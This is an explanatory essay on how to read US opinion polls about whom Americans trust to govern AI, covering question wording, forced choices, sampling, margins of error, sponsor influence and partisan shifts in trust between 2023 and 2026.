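# What public opinion polls show about whom people trust to govern AI

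## What the polls ask and how to read them

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) effectively, and most also doubt that companies will develop it responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or no confidence in companies. When a pollster makes them choose between the two, though, most choose the government. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of likely voters, 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards and 24% wanted companies to.

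The two results are compatible. To see why, a reader has to look at which job each question is about and which answers it allows before looking at the percentages.

### Who makes the rules, and which job a question names

As of December 2026, several kinds of institution make rules for AI. National governments legislate, and the European Union has its AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have written their own against the wishes of the White House (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). One bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith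 expect the "patchwork" of state laws to survive the November midterms, though they think a federal standard could follow once Democrats take both chambers in January. AI companies also write, apply and revise their own safety policies.

"Governing AI" can mean writing rules, enforcing them, or testing the most advanced models before the public gets them. In the United States, a government office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such testing by agreement with several companies. Governing AI can also mean companies developing and using it responsibly, whatever the rules are. A person might trust an institution with one of these jobs and not with another.

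Pollsters do not always say which job they mean. The AI Policy Institute's question on standards combines two jobs, since its government option has federal officials both set the standards and evaluate whether companies meet them. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in September 2026 how much people trust the leaders of AI companies, without naming a job, and 74% answered "not so much" or "none at all". In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, which is strong evidence that people want a rule but doesn't show whom they would trust to write it.

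This matters most for Pew's pair of questions, because news reports so easily turn them into a contest between government and companies. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the published list of questions and results, gives the wording. Pew asked how much confidence people have in the US government to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in US companies to "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Someone can think that restaurant inspectors are useless and most restaurants are clean without wanting restaurants to take over the inspections. Similarly, the difference between 67% and 59% does not show that Americans would rather have companies regulate AI, because Pew did not ask that question.

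Some evidence suggests that people answer the pair as two separate questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, reported the answers of AI experts as well as the public. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business, but the two groups held similar views on the government's ability to regulate.

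### Ratings, forced choices and pick-lists

In a rating question, respondents say how much they trust a single institution, without comparing it with others. Both questions in Pew's pair are rating questions. In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick one of two or more described options, though they can usually answer "not sure" instead. In a pick-list question, they select several items from a list, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

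Suppose a pollster asks a hypothetical respondent, Dana, to rate her confidence in several groups on AI. She answers "not too much" for the federal government, "none" for AI companies and "not too much" for independent experts, so the poll counts her as distrusting all three. A second pollster asks her to choose between government-led and company-led standards, and she picks the government, though she trusts it no more than before. A third lets her choose up to three bodies from a list. She picks the experts and a federal agency, and is counted among the people who "most trust" each of them.

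Most people can choose the government over companies in a forced-choice question even when most people distrust the government. Suppose 30 people in 100 trust the government, and all of them choose it. If half of the 70 who distrust it distrust companies even more, and so choose the government too, it gets 65% of the answers.

The result of a forced choice depends on how the pollster describes the options. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to its methods, gives an example from January 2002. When asked whether President Bush should focus more on "domestic policy" or "foreign policy", 52% chose domestic policy and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" for half the sample, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. The result also depends on which options the pollster leaves out. A respondent who wants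 experts outside both government and industry to set AI standards has no good answer when asked to choose between government and companies.

Some polls ask respondents to choose the bodies they trust most from a list. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which respondents could pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came top with 48%. The list also included a new federal AI agency that does not exist yet, and it is easier to think well of an agency with no record. AI companies got 21%, but the other 79% of respondents do not necessarily distrust them, because each respondent could pick only three bodies.

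Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* tested how far lists can mislead, in a 2018 experiment that split 4,581 adults at random. Half ticked items on a list of unpleasant experiences, and half answered yes or no to each item separately. (Pew calls the yes-or-no version "forced-choice", which is a different use of the term.) The separate questions produced figures 8 percentage points higher on average, but the ranking of the items hardly changed. Pew's questions were about events, and Navigator capped the number of picks, so the 8-point gap does not carry over to trust in AI regulators. Even so, the ranking from a pick-list is probably more reliable than its percentages.

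The last format, in which pollsters read out a single statement and ask whether people agree, needs more caution than the others. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, a tendency called acquiescence, and Pew's guide reports that it is stronger among less educated and less informed people. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, a paper on survey measurement, describes the same problem in research on false beliefs. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements in favour of controls on AI, such as one calling for a guaranteed "off switch". Support that broad is surely not all acquiescence, but respondents had no opposing statement to choose, and the results don't show how many points the format added.

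### Who answers

Pew interviews adults, while other pollsters interview registered voters or likely voters, meaning those they expect to vote. Roughly a third of eligible Americans sit out presidential elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), and predicting who will vote involves guesswork. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 95% said they had voted in 2024, so its figures describe a more politically engaged public than Pew's do. Surveys run in many countries often report a median, which is the middle country's percentage, not the share of all the people interviewed.

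How people are recruited into the sample matters more. A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling, so that nearly everyone had a chance of inclusion. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pew builds its panel by drawing random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, sending each household a letter and some money, and inviting the adult with the next birthday. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for rewards. The AI Policy Institute says its sample comes from "web panels", which normally means opt-in ones.

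Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers. If graduates make up half of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else's as 1.3. Weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster measured. Pew typically adjusts for 12 characteristics. The AI Policy Institute lists gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, plus whether people passed attention checks.

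Opt-in panels also attract people who click through surveys for the money. Pew Research Center has noted that they tend to answer "yes" or "approve", which makes agree-or-disagree questions even less reliable on such panels. These respondents are hard to screen out. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three screening methods, and one of them, matching respondents to voter files, increased error because it removed genuine people. Chatbots seem to be a smaller problem so far, though rates vary by survey company. In a study covered by Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked machine-written, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth did. The survey firm Prolific funded that study and built the detector.

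Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that does both random and opt-in sampling, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer signals accuracy. They are right that few people take part. Of the people in Pew's panel who were invited to the February survey, 87% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. But Pew's own analyses found that errors in opt-in samples can be twice as large on average as those in random samples. Langer Research Associates (2026), a survey research firm, also cites recent work by Pape and Price in which question wording changed answers less in probability panels than in opt-in ones. Because the questions here are so sensitive to wording, that is a good reason to give Pew's figures more weight, without treating them as exact.

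The polls also differ in how they group people by party. Pew counts leaners, independents who say they lean towards a party, with that party. In its February sample, 28% called themselves Republicans and 27% Democrats; including leaners raises those shares to 46% and 49%. The AI Policy Institute counts leaners as independents, and they make up 62% of that group. Its "Republicans" are therefore a narrower group than Pew's.

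### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a percentage within which chance in sampling would usually place the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means the range should contain the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. For 1,001 respondents and a result of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,001 and taking the square root gives 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The margin is widest for results near 50%. For a result of 20%, it would be 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

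Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some answers count more than others carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians call the correction a design effect, which Langer Research Associates defines as a measure of how far sampling variability departs from that of a simple random sample. For Pew's 5,119 respondents, the formula without this correction gives a margin of 1.4 points, and Pew states 1.6. For the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents, it gives 3.1 points, and the institute states 4.2, the margin for a simple random sample of about 540 people.

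Subgroups have even wider margins of error. The institute surveyed about 305 independents, so the margin for their answers is at least 5.6 points either way. The margin on a lead, the gap between two answers to one question, is up to double the margin on a single percentage.

The margin of error covers only chance in sampling. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from AAPOR, the professional body for American pollsters, adds that the margin does not apply to opt-in polls, because nobody knows what chance each person had of being included. The margin also leaves out errors caused by people the pollster could not reach, people who refused, and the wording of the questions. Election polls show how large these errors can be, because they can be checked against results. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 election polls with certified results from 1998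 to 2025. About 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, compared with the 5% that chance alone would produce.

Polls about trust in AI regulators never get such a check, so it is sensible to double the stated margin of error. The institute's 38-point gap between government and companies is still much larger than the doubled margin, but a 3-point difference between two polls falls within it.

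### Sponsors and questionnaires

Many AI polls come from organisations with policy aims. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) described the AI Policy Institute as favouring a cautious approach to deploying AI, and Navigator Research offers "message guidance" on its website alongside its surveys. A policy aim does not make the numbers false, but it can influence which questions a sponsor pays for, how it words them, and which results it publishes. Selective publication is the hardest of these for an outsider to detect.

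The remedy is to read the questionnaire, which the institute has published. The choice between government-led and company-led standards is question 16. Respondents had already answered five questions about testing, reviewing or regulating AI models, two of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Earlier questions can affect later answers: in a 2008 Pew experiment, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the country when they had just been asked about President Bush, compared with 78% when they had not. The wording of question 16 also differs between the options. The government option describes "clear" standards, while the company option has companies grading themselves. None of the 35 published questions has people rate their confidence in the federal government to do the job. To its credit, the institute included critics' arguments in many questions, offered "not sure"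 as an answer, and released the full wording with results by party. It would take a split-sample experiment to find out whether the question order raised the 62%, and by how much.

Readers can run the same check on any poll whose sponsor publishes a "topline", the document with exact wording and full results. They can compare the headline with the question, then read the questions just before it. Even a careful topline may be incomplete. Pew's has a note directly above the two confidence questions saying that Pew held back additional questions.

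## How much Americans trust government and companies, and how party matters

Pew surveys in 2023 found that most Americans who had heard of AI distrusted companies' use of it, and that most who had heard of ChatGPT worried that the government would regulate chatbots too little. Neither result can serve as a baseline for measuring change, because Pew asked each question of only part of its sample and later changed the wording.

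### Pew's surveys of 2023

In a May survey of 5,101 adults, Pew Research Center (2023) asked the 4,566 who had heard at least a little about AI how much they trusted companies to make responsible decisions about using it in their products. Only 2% answered "a great deal" and 22% "some". *Key findings about Americans and data privacy* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reports that 70% had little or no trust. That is about 61% of all adults, since 13% had heard nothing about AI and were not asked.

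That is very close to the 59% who lacked confidence in companies in 2024 and again in 2026. Part of the match may be coincidence, because the questions differed. The 2023 question was about trust, and its milder negative answer was "very little". The later question was about confidence, and its milder negative answer was "not too much". The 2023 question also came late in a survey about privacy, just after one on how companies would use the personal information they collect with AI. Most people had just said that companies would use it in ways that made people uncomfortable. So the apparent fall from 70% to 59% is not evidence that people have come to trust companies more.

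Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 5,057 adults in July 2023 and asked the 3,813 who had heard of ChatGPT, about three-quarters of the sample, about government regulation as chatbots like it spread. Of those asked, 67% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 31% that it would go too far. Governing (2023), a magazine about state and local government, reported the 67% as a finding about generative AI without saying who had answered. It also reported that 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats worried about too much regulation.

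McClain and colleagues reported that when Pew asked about AI regulation in general in 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried that it would not go far enough. Among the public as a whole, 16% said they were unsure. The 2023 question had not offered that answer, so the two years' percentages are not comparable. In both years, though, both parties worried more about too little regulation than too much.

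### The question Pew repeated

People who want more regulation may still doubt that the government can deliver it. Pew has twice asked Americans, in the same words, how much confidence they have in the government and in companies on AI. In August 2024 (5,410 adults), 62% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or none in companies. In February 2026 (5,119 adults), the figures were 67% and 59%.

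In Pew Research Center's full results, the increase in distrust of government came from the share answering "none", which rose from 21% to 26% in 2026, while the share answering "not too much" stayed at 41%. The share with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the government fell from 7% to 5%. For companies, the share giving each answer changed by no more than 2 points.

To test whether chance could explain the 5-point rise, the margin-of-error formula has to allow for chance in both surveys:

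margin on the change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For 2024, 0.62 × 0.38 divided by 5,410 gives 0.0000435. For 2026, 0.67 × 0.33 divided by 5,119 gives 0.0000432. The square root of their sum is 0.0093, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin on the change of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Because of weighting, Pew's stated margin for 2026 is about a sixth wider than this simple formula gives. The same correction raises the margin on the change to about 2.1 points.

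The rise is small but probably real. It is more than twice the margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Doubling the margin seems sensible for a single poll, to allow for other errors, and the rise only just exceeds the resulting 4.3 points. But doubling is probably too strict here, because Pew used the same panel and wording both times, so a flaw in either would have affected both results in much the same way.

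AI experts were only a little more confident than the public. Of the experts Pew surveyed in 2024, 53% lacked confidence in the government and 55% lacked confidence in companies. Where they worked made a bigger difference to their views of companies. University experts were 21 points more likely to lack confidence in companies than experts in private business were. Experts in business may know more about how firms behave, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. They don't seem to be more trusting in general, since their views of the government were similar to those of university experts.

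### How the parties changed places

The national change was small, but the changes within each party were large. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters, including leaners, who had little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | Aug 2024 | Feb 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
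| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

In 2024 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, by 16 points, but by 2026 Democrats were the more doubtful party, by 13 points. The parties had agreed about companies in 2024, but Gottfried and colleagues found a 12-point gap in 2026. The national figure for companies stayed at 59% only because the two parties moved in opposite directions by similar amounts.

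If each party's supporters make up about half the sample, the margin of error for a change within one party is a little over 3 points. All four changes exceed it, but the two on companies are less certain than the Democrats' 20-point change on government and could partly reflect sampling error. Even after these changes, most people in both parties lacked confidence in both government and companies.

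Republicans were already the more trusting party in a Pew survey of 3,605 adults taken between those two points, in March 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. A third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 54% of Democrats, who were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Most people in both parties distrusted China, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats.

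These figures are not comparable with those in the table. Across both parties, 47% distrusted "the U.S." in March 2025, well below the 62% and 67% who lacked confidence in "the U.S. government". Distrust is unlikely to have fallen by 15 points in seven months and then risen by 20 in the next eleven. More likely, respondents took "the U.S." to mean something broader than the federal government, such as the country's courts, states and universities, or the country itself. Asking about the U.S. alongside China may also have made it look better.

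### Party loyalty or a verdict on policy

Between August 2024 and February 2026, the presidency passed from Joe Biden, a Democrat, to Donald Trump, a Republican. People may trust a government run by their own party whatever the subject, or they may be judging what the government has done about AI. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and has signed an executive order restricting states from passing their own AI laws.

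The best evidence that party loyalty affects trust comes from Fox News, which has asked registered voters since 2023 how confident they are that the federal government can "properly regulate" AI. In April 2023, under Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans were confident. In June 2025, under Trump, 30% of Democrats, 52% of Republicans and 25% of independents were. Overall confidence barely moved, from 39% to 38%. If each party supplied about 400 of the roughly 1,000 voters in each poll, the margin of error on a change within a party would be about 7 points before weighting, so the 20-point fall among Democrats and the 21-point rise among Republicans are well outside it.

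The timing of the polls also suggests that party loyalty shaped people's answers. Pew's March 2025 survey took place about two months after Trump returned to office, and Fox's June poll came months before the order on state laws. Few people can have formed a considered view of the administration's AI policy by then, but they knew which party held the presidency. The pattern extends beyond AI. Pew's privacy research found that worry about how the government uses people's data grew among Republicans and held steady among Democrats between 2019, when Trump was president, and 2023, when Biden was. A similar link between trust and support for the governing party appears in other countries.

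Policy is a weaker explanation for why Republicans as a group gained confidence in the regulator. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 68% of Republicans in an October 2026 survey by the University of Southern California (USC) said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. People who want more regulation than they are getting have little reason to become more confident in the regulator. However, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competing with countries like China. Pew did not define "effectively", so some Republicans may count light regulation as effective.

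Democrats' trust probably depends on policy as well as party. They worried more than Republicans about weak regulation even while Biden was president. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and in the USC survey 86% of Democrats wanted more regulation of AI. A president who opposes slowing AI down gives them a specific reason to doubt the government. Democrats' views shifted more than twice as much as Republicans' in Pew's surveys, but the two parties shifted equally in Fox's polls, so the support for this explanation is weak. Democrats' trust in the EU is also ambiguous evidence, since they may like its AI rules or may just like the EU.

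Party loyalty also has limits. A year into Trump's term, 61% of Republicans still lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats and people who lean Democratic are about half of the public, so a fair number of Republicans must have disapproved too. At least one of Trump's AI policies, the order on state laws, looks unpopular in its own right. When Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked about the order in January, 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws and 24% said they should not.

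The new partisan gap in trust in companies is harder to explain, because neither party runs them. Party loyalty could explain it only indirectly, if people had come to see AI companies as allies of the administration and rated them accordingly. Another possible explanation is that people who think the government has stopped restraining companies may expect them to behave worse. Pew's figures are consistent with both explanations. If loyalty is the reason, the gap may already be changing, since by September 2026 leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown that Trump opposed.

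Party loyalty explains most of the reversal in trust in government, and policy may explain some of the change among Democrats. A proper test would describe the same AI policy to all respondents, tell a random half that a Democratic administration had adopted it and the other half that a Republican one had, and compare their answers.

### Other ratings from 2026

Other polls on the federal government this year got results close to Pew's. In January, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence that the government could properly regulate AI, up from 59% in April 2023, while 36% had at least some confidence. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which a majority (57%) was confident. In May, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults in which two-thirds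 expected that government policy would "certainly or probably" not make sure AI is used in appropriate ways. Democrats and independents shared that view, and Republicans were divided.

CBS asked people for a prediction, Fox asked how confident they were, and the two polls recruited people differently. Their results were still within a few points of Pew's 67%, which is a good reason to believe that roughly two-thirds of Americans doubt the federal government on AI.

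Figures for companies vary more, partly because pollsters ask about different groups. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. In Pew's February survey, only 21% had no confidence in US companies. The differences in subject and wording could produce much of that gap, though some loss of trust is also plausible after a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents.

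Gallup and Bentley University have repeatedly asked the same question about trust in businesses that use AI, not only those that build it, which makes their polling a better guide to change. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat above 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell more steeply, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remain the most trusting political group, but their trust fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop of any party group, so having their party in the White House has evidently not kept them from losing trust in businesses' use of AI.

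Respondents to USC's October survey of 2,980 adults trusted companies less than the government, the reverse of Pew's order. When asked about trust to act for the good of society, 71% chose the most negative answer, "no trust at all," for big tech companies, compared with 59% for the national government. Most Republicans shared the distrust of big tech. However, the question was about the development of data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Someone who objects to a company's data center may have a different opinion of its AI models, and approving a building is a different job for a government from regulating software.

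In a Fox poll in May, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 51% said so of the federal government and 39% of state governments (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). These figures don't directly measure trust, since people may assign a company responsibility because they trust it or because they think it caused the problems and should fix them.

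Neither political party has gained much from the public's discontent. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and the rest chose one party or the other. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly 3 in 10 of each chose neither. A poll of 1,000 registered voters that The Washington Times (2026) covered in March had similar results. In that poll, 33% called both parties inadequate on AI policy, 24% saw little difference, 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Yet when Fox asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 97% named one. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, a lead within the margin of error.

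## Whom Americans choose when several candidates are offered

Ratings show that Americans doubt both the government and companies, but polls that offer several candidates are a better guide to whom they would choose. Independent experts usually come first when they are listed, and when they are not, the government usually beats companies. The size of the lead depends heavily on how the pollster describes each candidate.

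### An early comparison of many institutions

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) compared public confidence in 21 institutions, including university researchers, the military and named companies. GovAI (2019), the Oxford research centre where Zhang and Dafoe worked, first published the results. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults from its online panel in June 2018. One question asked how much confidence people had in an institution to develop AI, and another asked how much they had in it to manage AI "in the best interests of the public". For each question, respondents rated five institutions picked at random, so the ranking comes from comparing scores. Roughly 600 to 830 people rated each institution.

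The table shows the combined percentage of respondents who had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence, calculated from GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. A dash means the survey did not include the question.

| Institution | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | – |
| US military | 49% | – |
| "Tech companies" | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| Intergovernmental research bodies, such as CERN | 41% | 37% |
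| Amazon | 40% | 35% |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Apple | 37% | 33% |
| Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group | – | 39% |
| Scientific associations | – | 38% |
| United Nations | – | 29% |
| US federal government | – | 27% |
| State governments | – | 27% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

University researchers and the military ranked highest, but only as developers of AI. The survey did not list either as a candidate for managing AI, so it does not show whether Americans wanted them to govern it. On managing AI, tech companies were 15 points ahead of the federal government, a gap far larger than chance would explain.

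Tech companies' lead over two less familiar choices, the Partnership on AI and the scientific associations, disappears among people who gave an opinion, where all three score 48%. About one person in five answered "I don't know" about the Partnership and the associations, compared with 13% for tech companies.

"Tech companies" also did better than any company on the list, and Facebook did worst. Its chief executive had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak two months earlier, but Zhang and Dafoe had already found low confidence in the company in a 2017 pilot. People seem to think better of a general category than of its members, so "independent experts" might also do worse if a poll named particular ones.

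The survey is now a historical baseline, since it predates ChatGPT by more than four years and used OpenAI as its example of a non-profit. Newer polls have asked similar questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 whom they trusted as guides on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies were among those trusted, and about one in five adults trusted nobody.

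### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute has asked Americans to choose between government and industry more often than most pollsters have. Its first release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, says the field needed an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that the institute will advocate guardrails on AI.

That release reported a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, in which 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, 56% supported a federal agency to do so, and 14% opposed one. The other 30% were unsure about an agency, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

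The 82% probably came from an agree-or-disagree statement. The release does not give the wording, but a later questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, apparently from May 2024, asked whether people agreed that tech executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". 73% agreed and 14% disagreed. This format encourages people to agree regardless of what the statement says, but respondents did not agree with everything. Only 24% agreed that they did not care whether AI had generated what they were reading or watching.

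A poll taken three days after the institute's 2023 survey ended used a statement expressing trust instead of distrust. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports that 48% of 1,000 adults agreed that they trusted tech companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly, and 42% disagreed. Distrust was therefore 82% in the institute's poll and 42% in Ipsos'. If the polls differed only in the direction of the statement, and both wordings shifted answers by the same amount, the true figure would be the midpoint, 62%. That is a rough guess, because the polls also differed in whom they interviewed and what they asked people to trust companies with. I would not rely on the 82% to measure how many people distrusted the industry, but a majority probably did.

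In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,481 voters about broad approaches to regulation. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, and 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Support for the mandatory approach was 84% among Democrats and 76% among Republicans.

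The two figures add up to 104%, so they cannot be shares of a single either-or choice. The institute may have presented the approaches in pairs, as it did in June 2026. In that later poll, respondents preferred mandatory guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

### The charge of leading questions

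The institute's polling drew criticism in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models that the governor later vetoed. The American Prospect, a magazine that called the institute a "pro-regulation polling shop", reported that the institute had found support for the bill at 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. In *August 2024 statewide survey polling memo SB 1047* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% opposed after a question that included a warning that "burdensome regulations" could drive companies out of the state.

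The AI Policy Institute replied by writing a new poll with a critic, Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The questions gave each side's arguments. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported SB1047 and 25% opposed it. Support was 68% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

This is good evidence against the claim that wording created the majority. The result was 8 points below the institute's late-August figure, so the institute's usual wording may have added some support, but the Chamber's question seems to have shifted answers much more. The support was also fairly soft. When the joint poll named prominent people on each side, 48% sided with the bill's supporters and 33% with its opponents. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) found that 47%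 would vote for the bill.

### The choices voters made in June 2026

The institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters has its most useful set of choices. The table omits people who were not sure.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led safety standards | 62% | 67% | 61% | 57% |
| Company-led safety standards | 24% | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Required government review of advanced models | 65% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
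| Voluntary review | 22% | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| States may regulate until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States may set their own rules | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| States may not regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Support shared international standards | 55% | 55% | 49% | 60% |
| Oppose shared international standards | 26% | 28% | 33% | 16% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by no more than 8 points in any row. With about 350 people in each party, the margin of error on such a gap is nearly 10 points after accounting for weighting, so the poll does not show that the parties disagree on these choices.

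The wording is uneven. In the voluntary option on model review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test" their models, while in the other they "would be required to submit them for government safety review". These descriptions are nearly parallel, and neither mentions cost or delay, but only the second includes the word "safety". The pair on standards is less balanced because firms grade themselves only in the company option, although the question's introduction includes a serious argument for industry, that companies "understand the technology best".

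The question on international standards was the fairest of the four because it gave a fuller case against the proposal. It included the argument that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions. The lead was 29 points, smaller than on the questions about standards and review. The fuller opposing case may not explain the smaller lead, because the subject also differs.

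Seventy per cent would let states regulate AI for now, but 66% would bar state rules either immediately or once Congress has legislated. These groups overlap because some people would allow state rules only until Congress legislates. Other polls also suggest that people prefer the federal government to lead but don't want states to wait for it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 52% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March wanted the federal government to take the lead. In the joint California poll of 2024, 47% wanted the state to lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate.

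### When independent experts are on the list

The institute's choice between government and companies leaves out two popular alternatives. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. 54% said the government should make rules for AI companies, 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some people endorsed more than one approach.

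Industry does far better here than in the institute's poll, probably in large part because the polls describe its role differently. The institute's company option, in which firms follow and grade "their own" standards, resembles the one that only 16% accepted in Gallup's survey. Many Americans would accept industry rules that bind every company, and many of them see no conflict between such rules and government regulation.

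Most respondents (72%) wanted independent experts to test models before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its summary of that survey, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers AI use, trust in the technology and training, and has no new figures on who should make rules or run tests.

Navigator Research asked about regulating AI, not just testing it, in October 2026. Respondents could pick three bodies they trusted most:

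- independent experts outside government and the AI industry: 48%
- a new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
- none of those listed: 17%

*Who Do Americans Trust*, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, discusses what its data mean for the Democratic Party's prospects and describes "an improved environment" for the party. This partisan focus is a reason to check the poll's wording, though the preference for experts matches Gallup's finding on testing. The summary gives no figure for existing federal agencies, so it doesn't show whether people prefer a new regulator to the ones they have.

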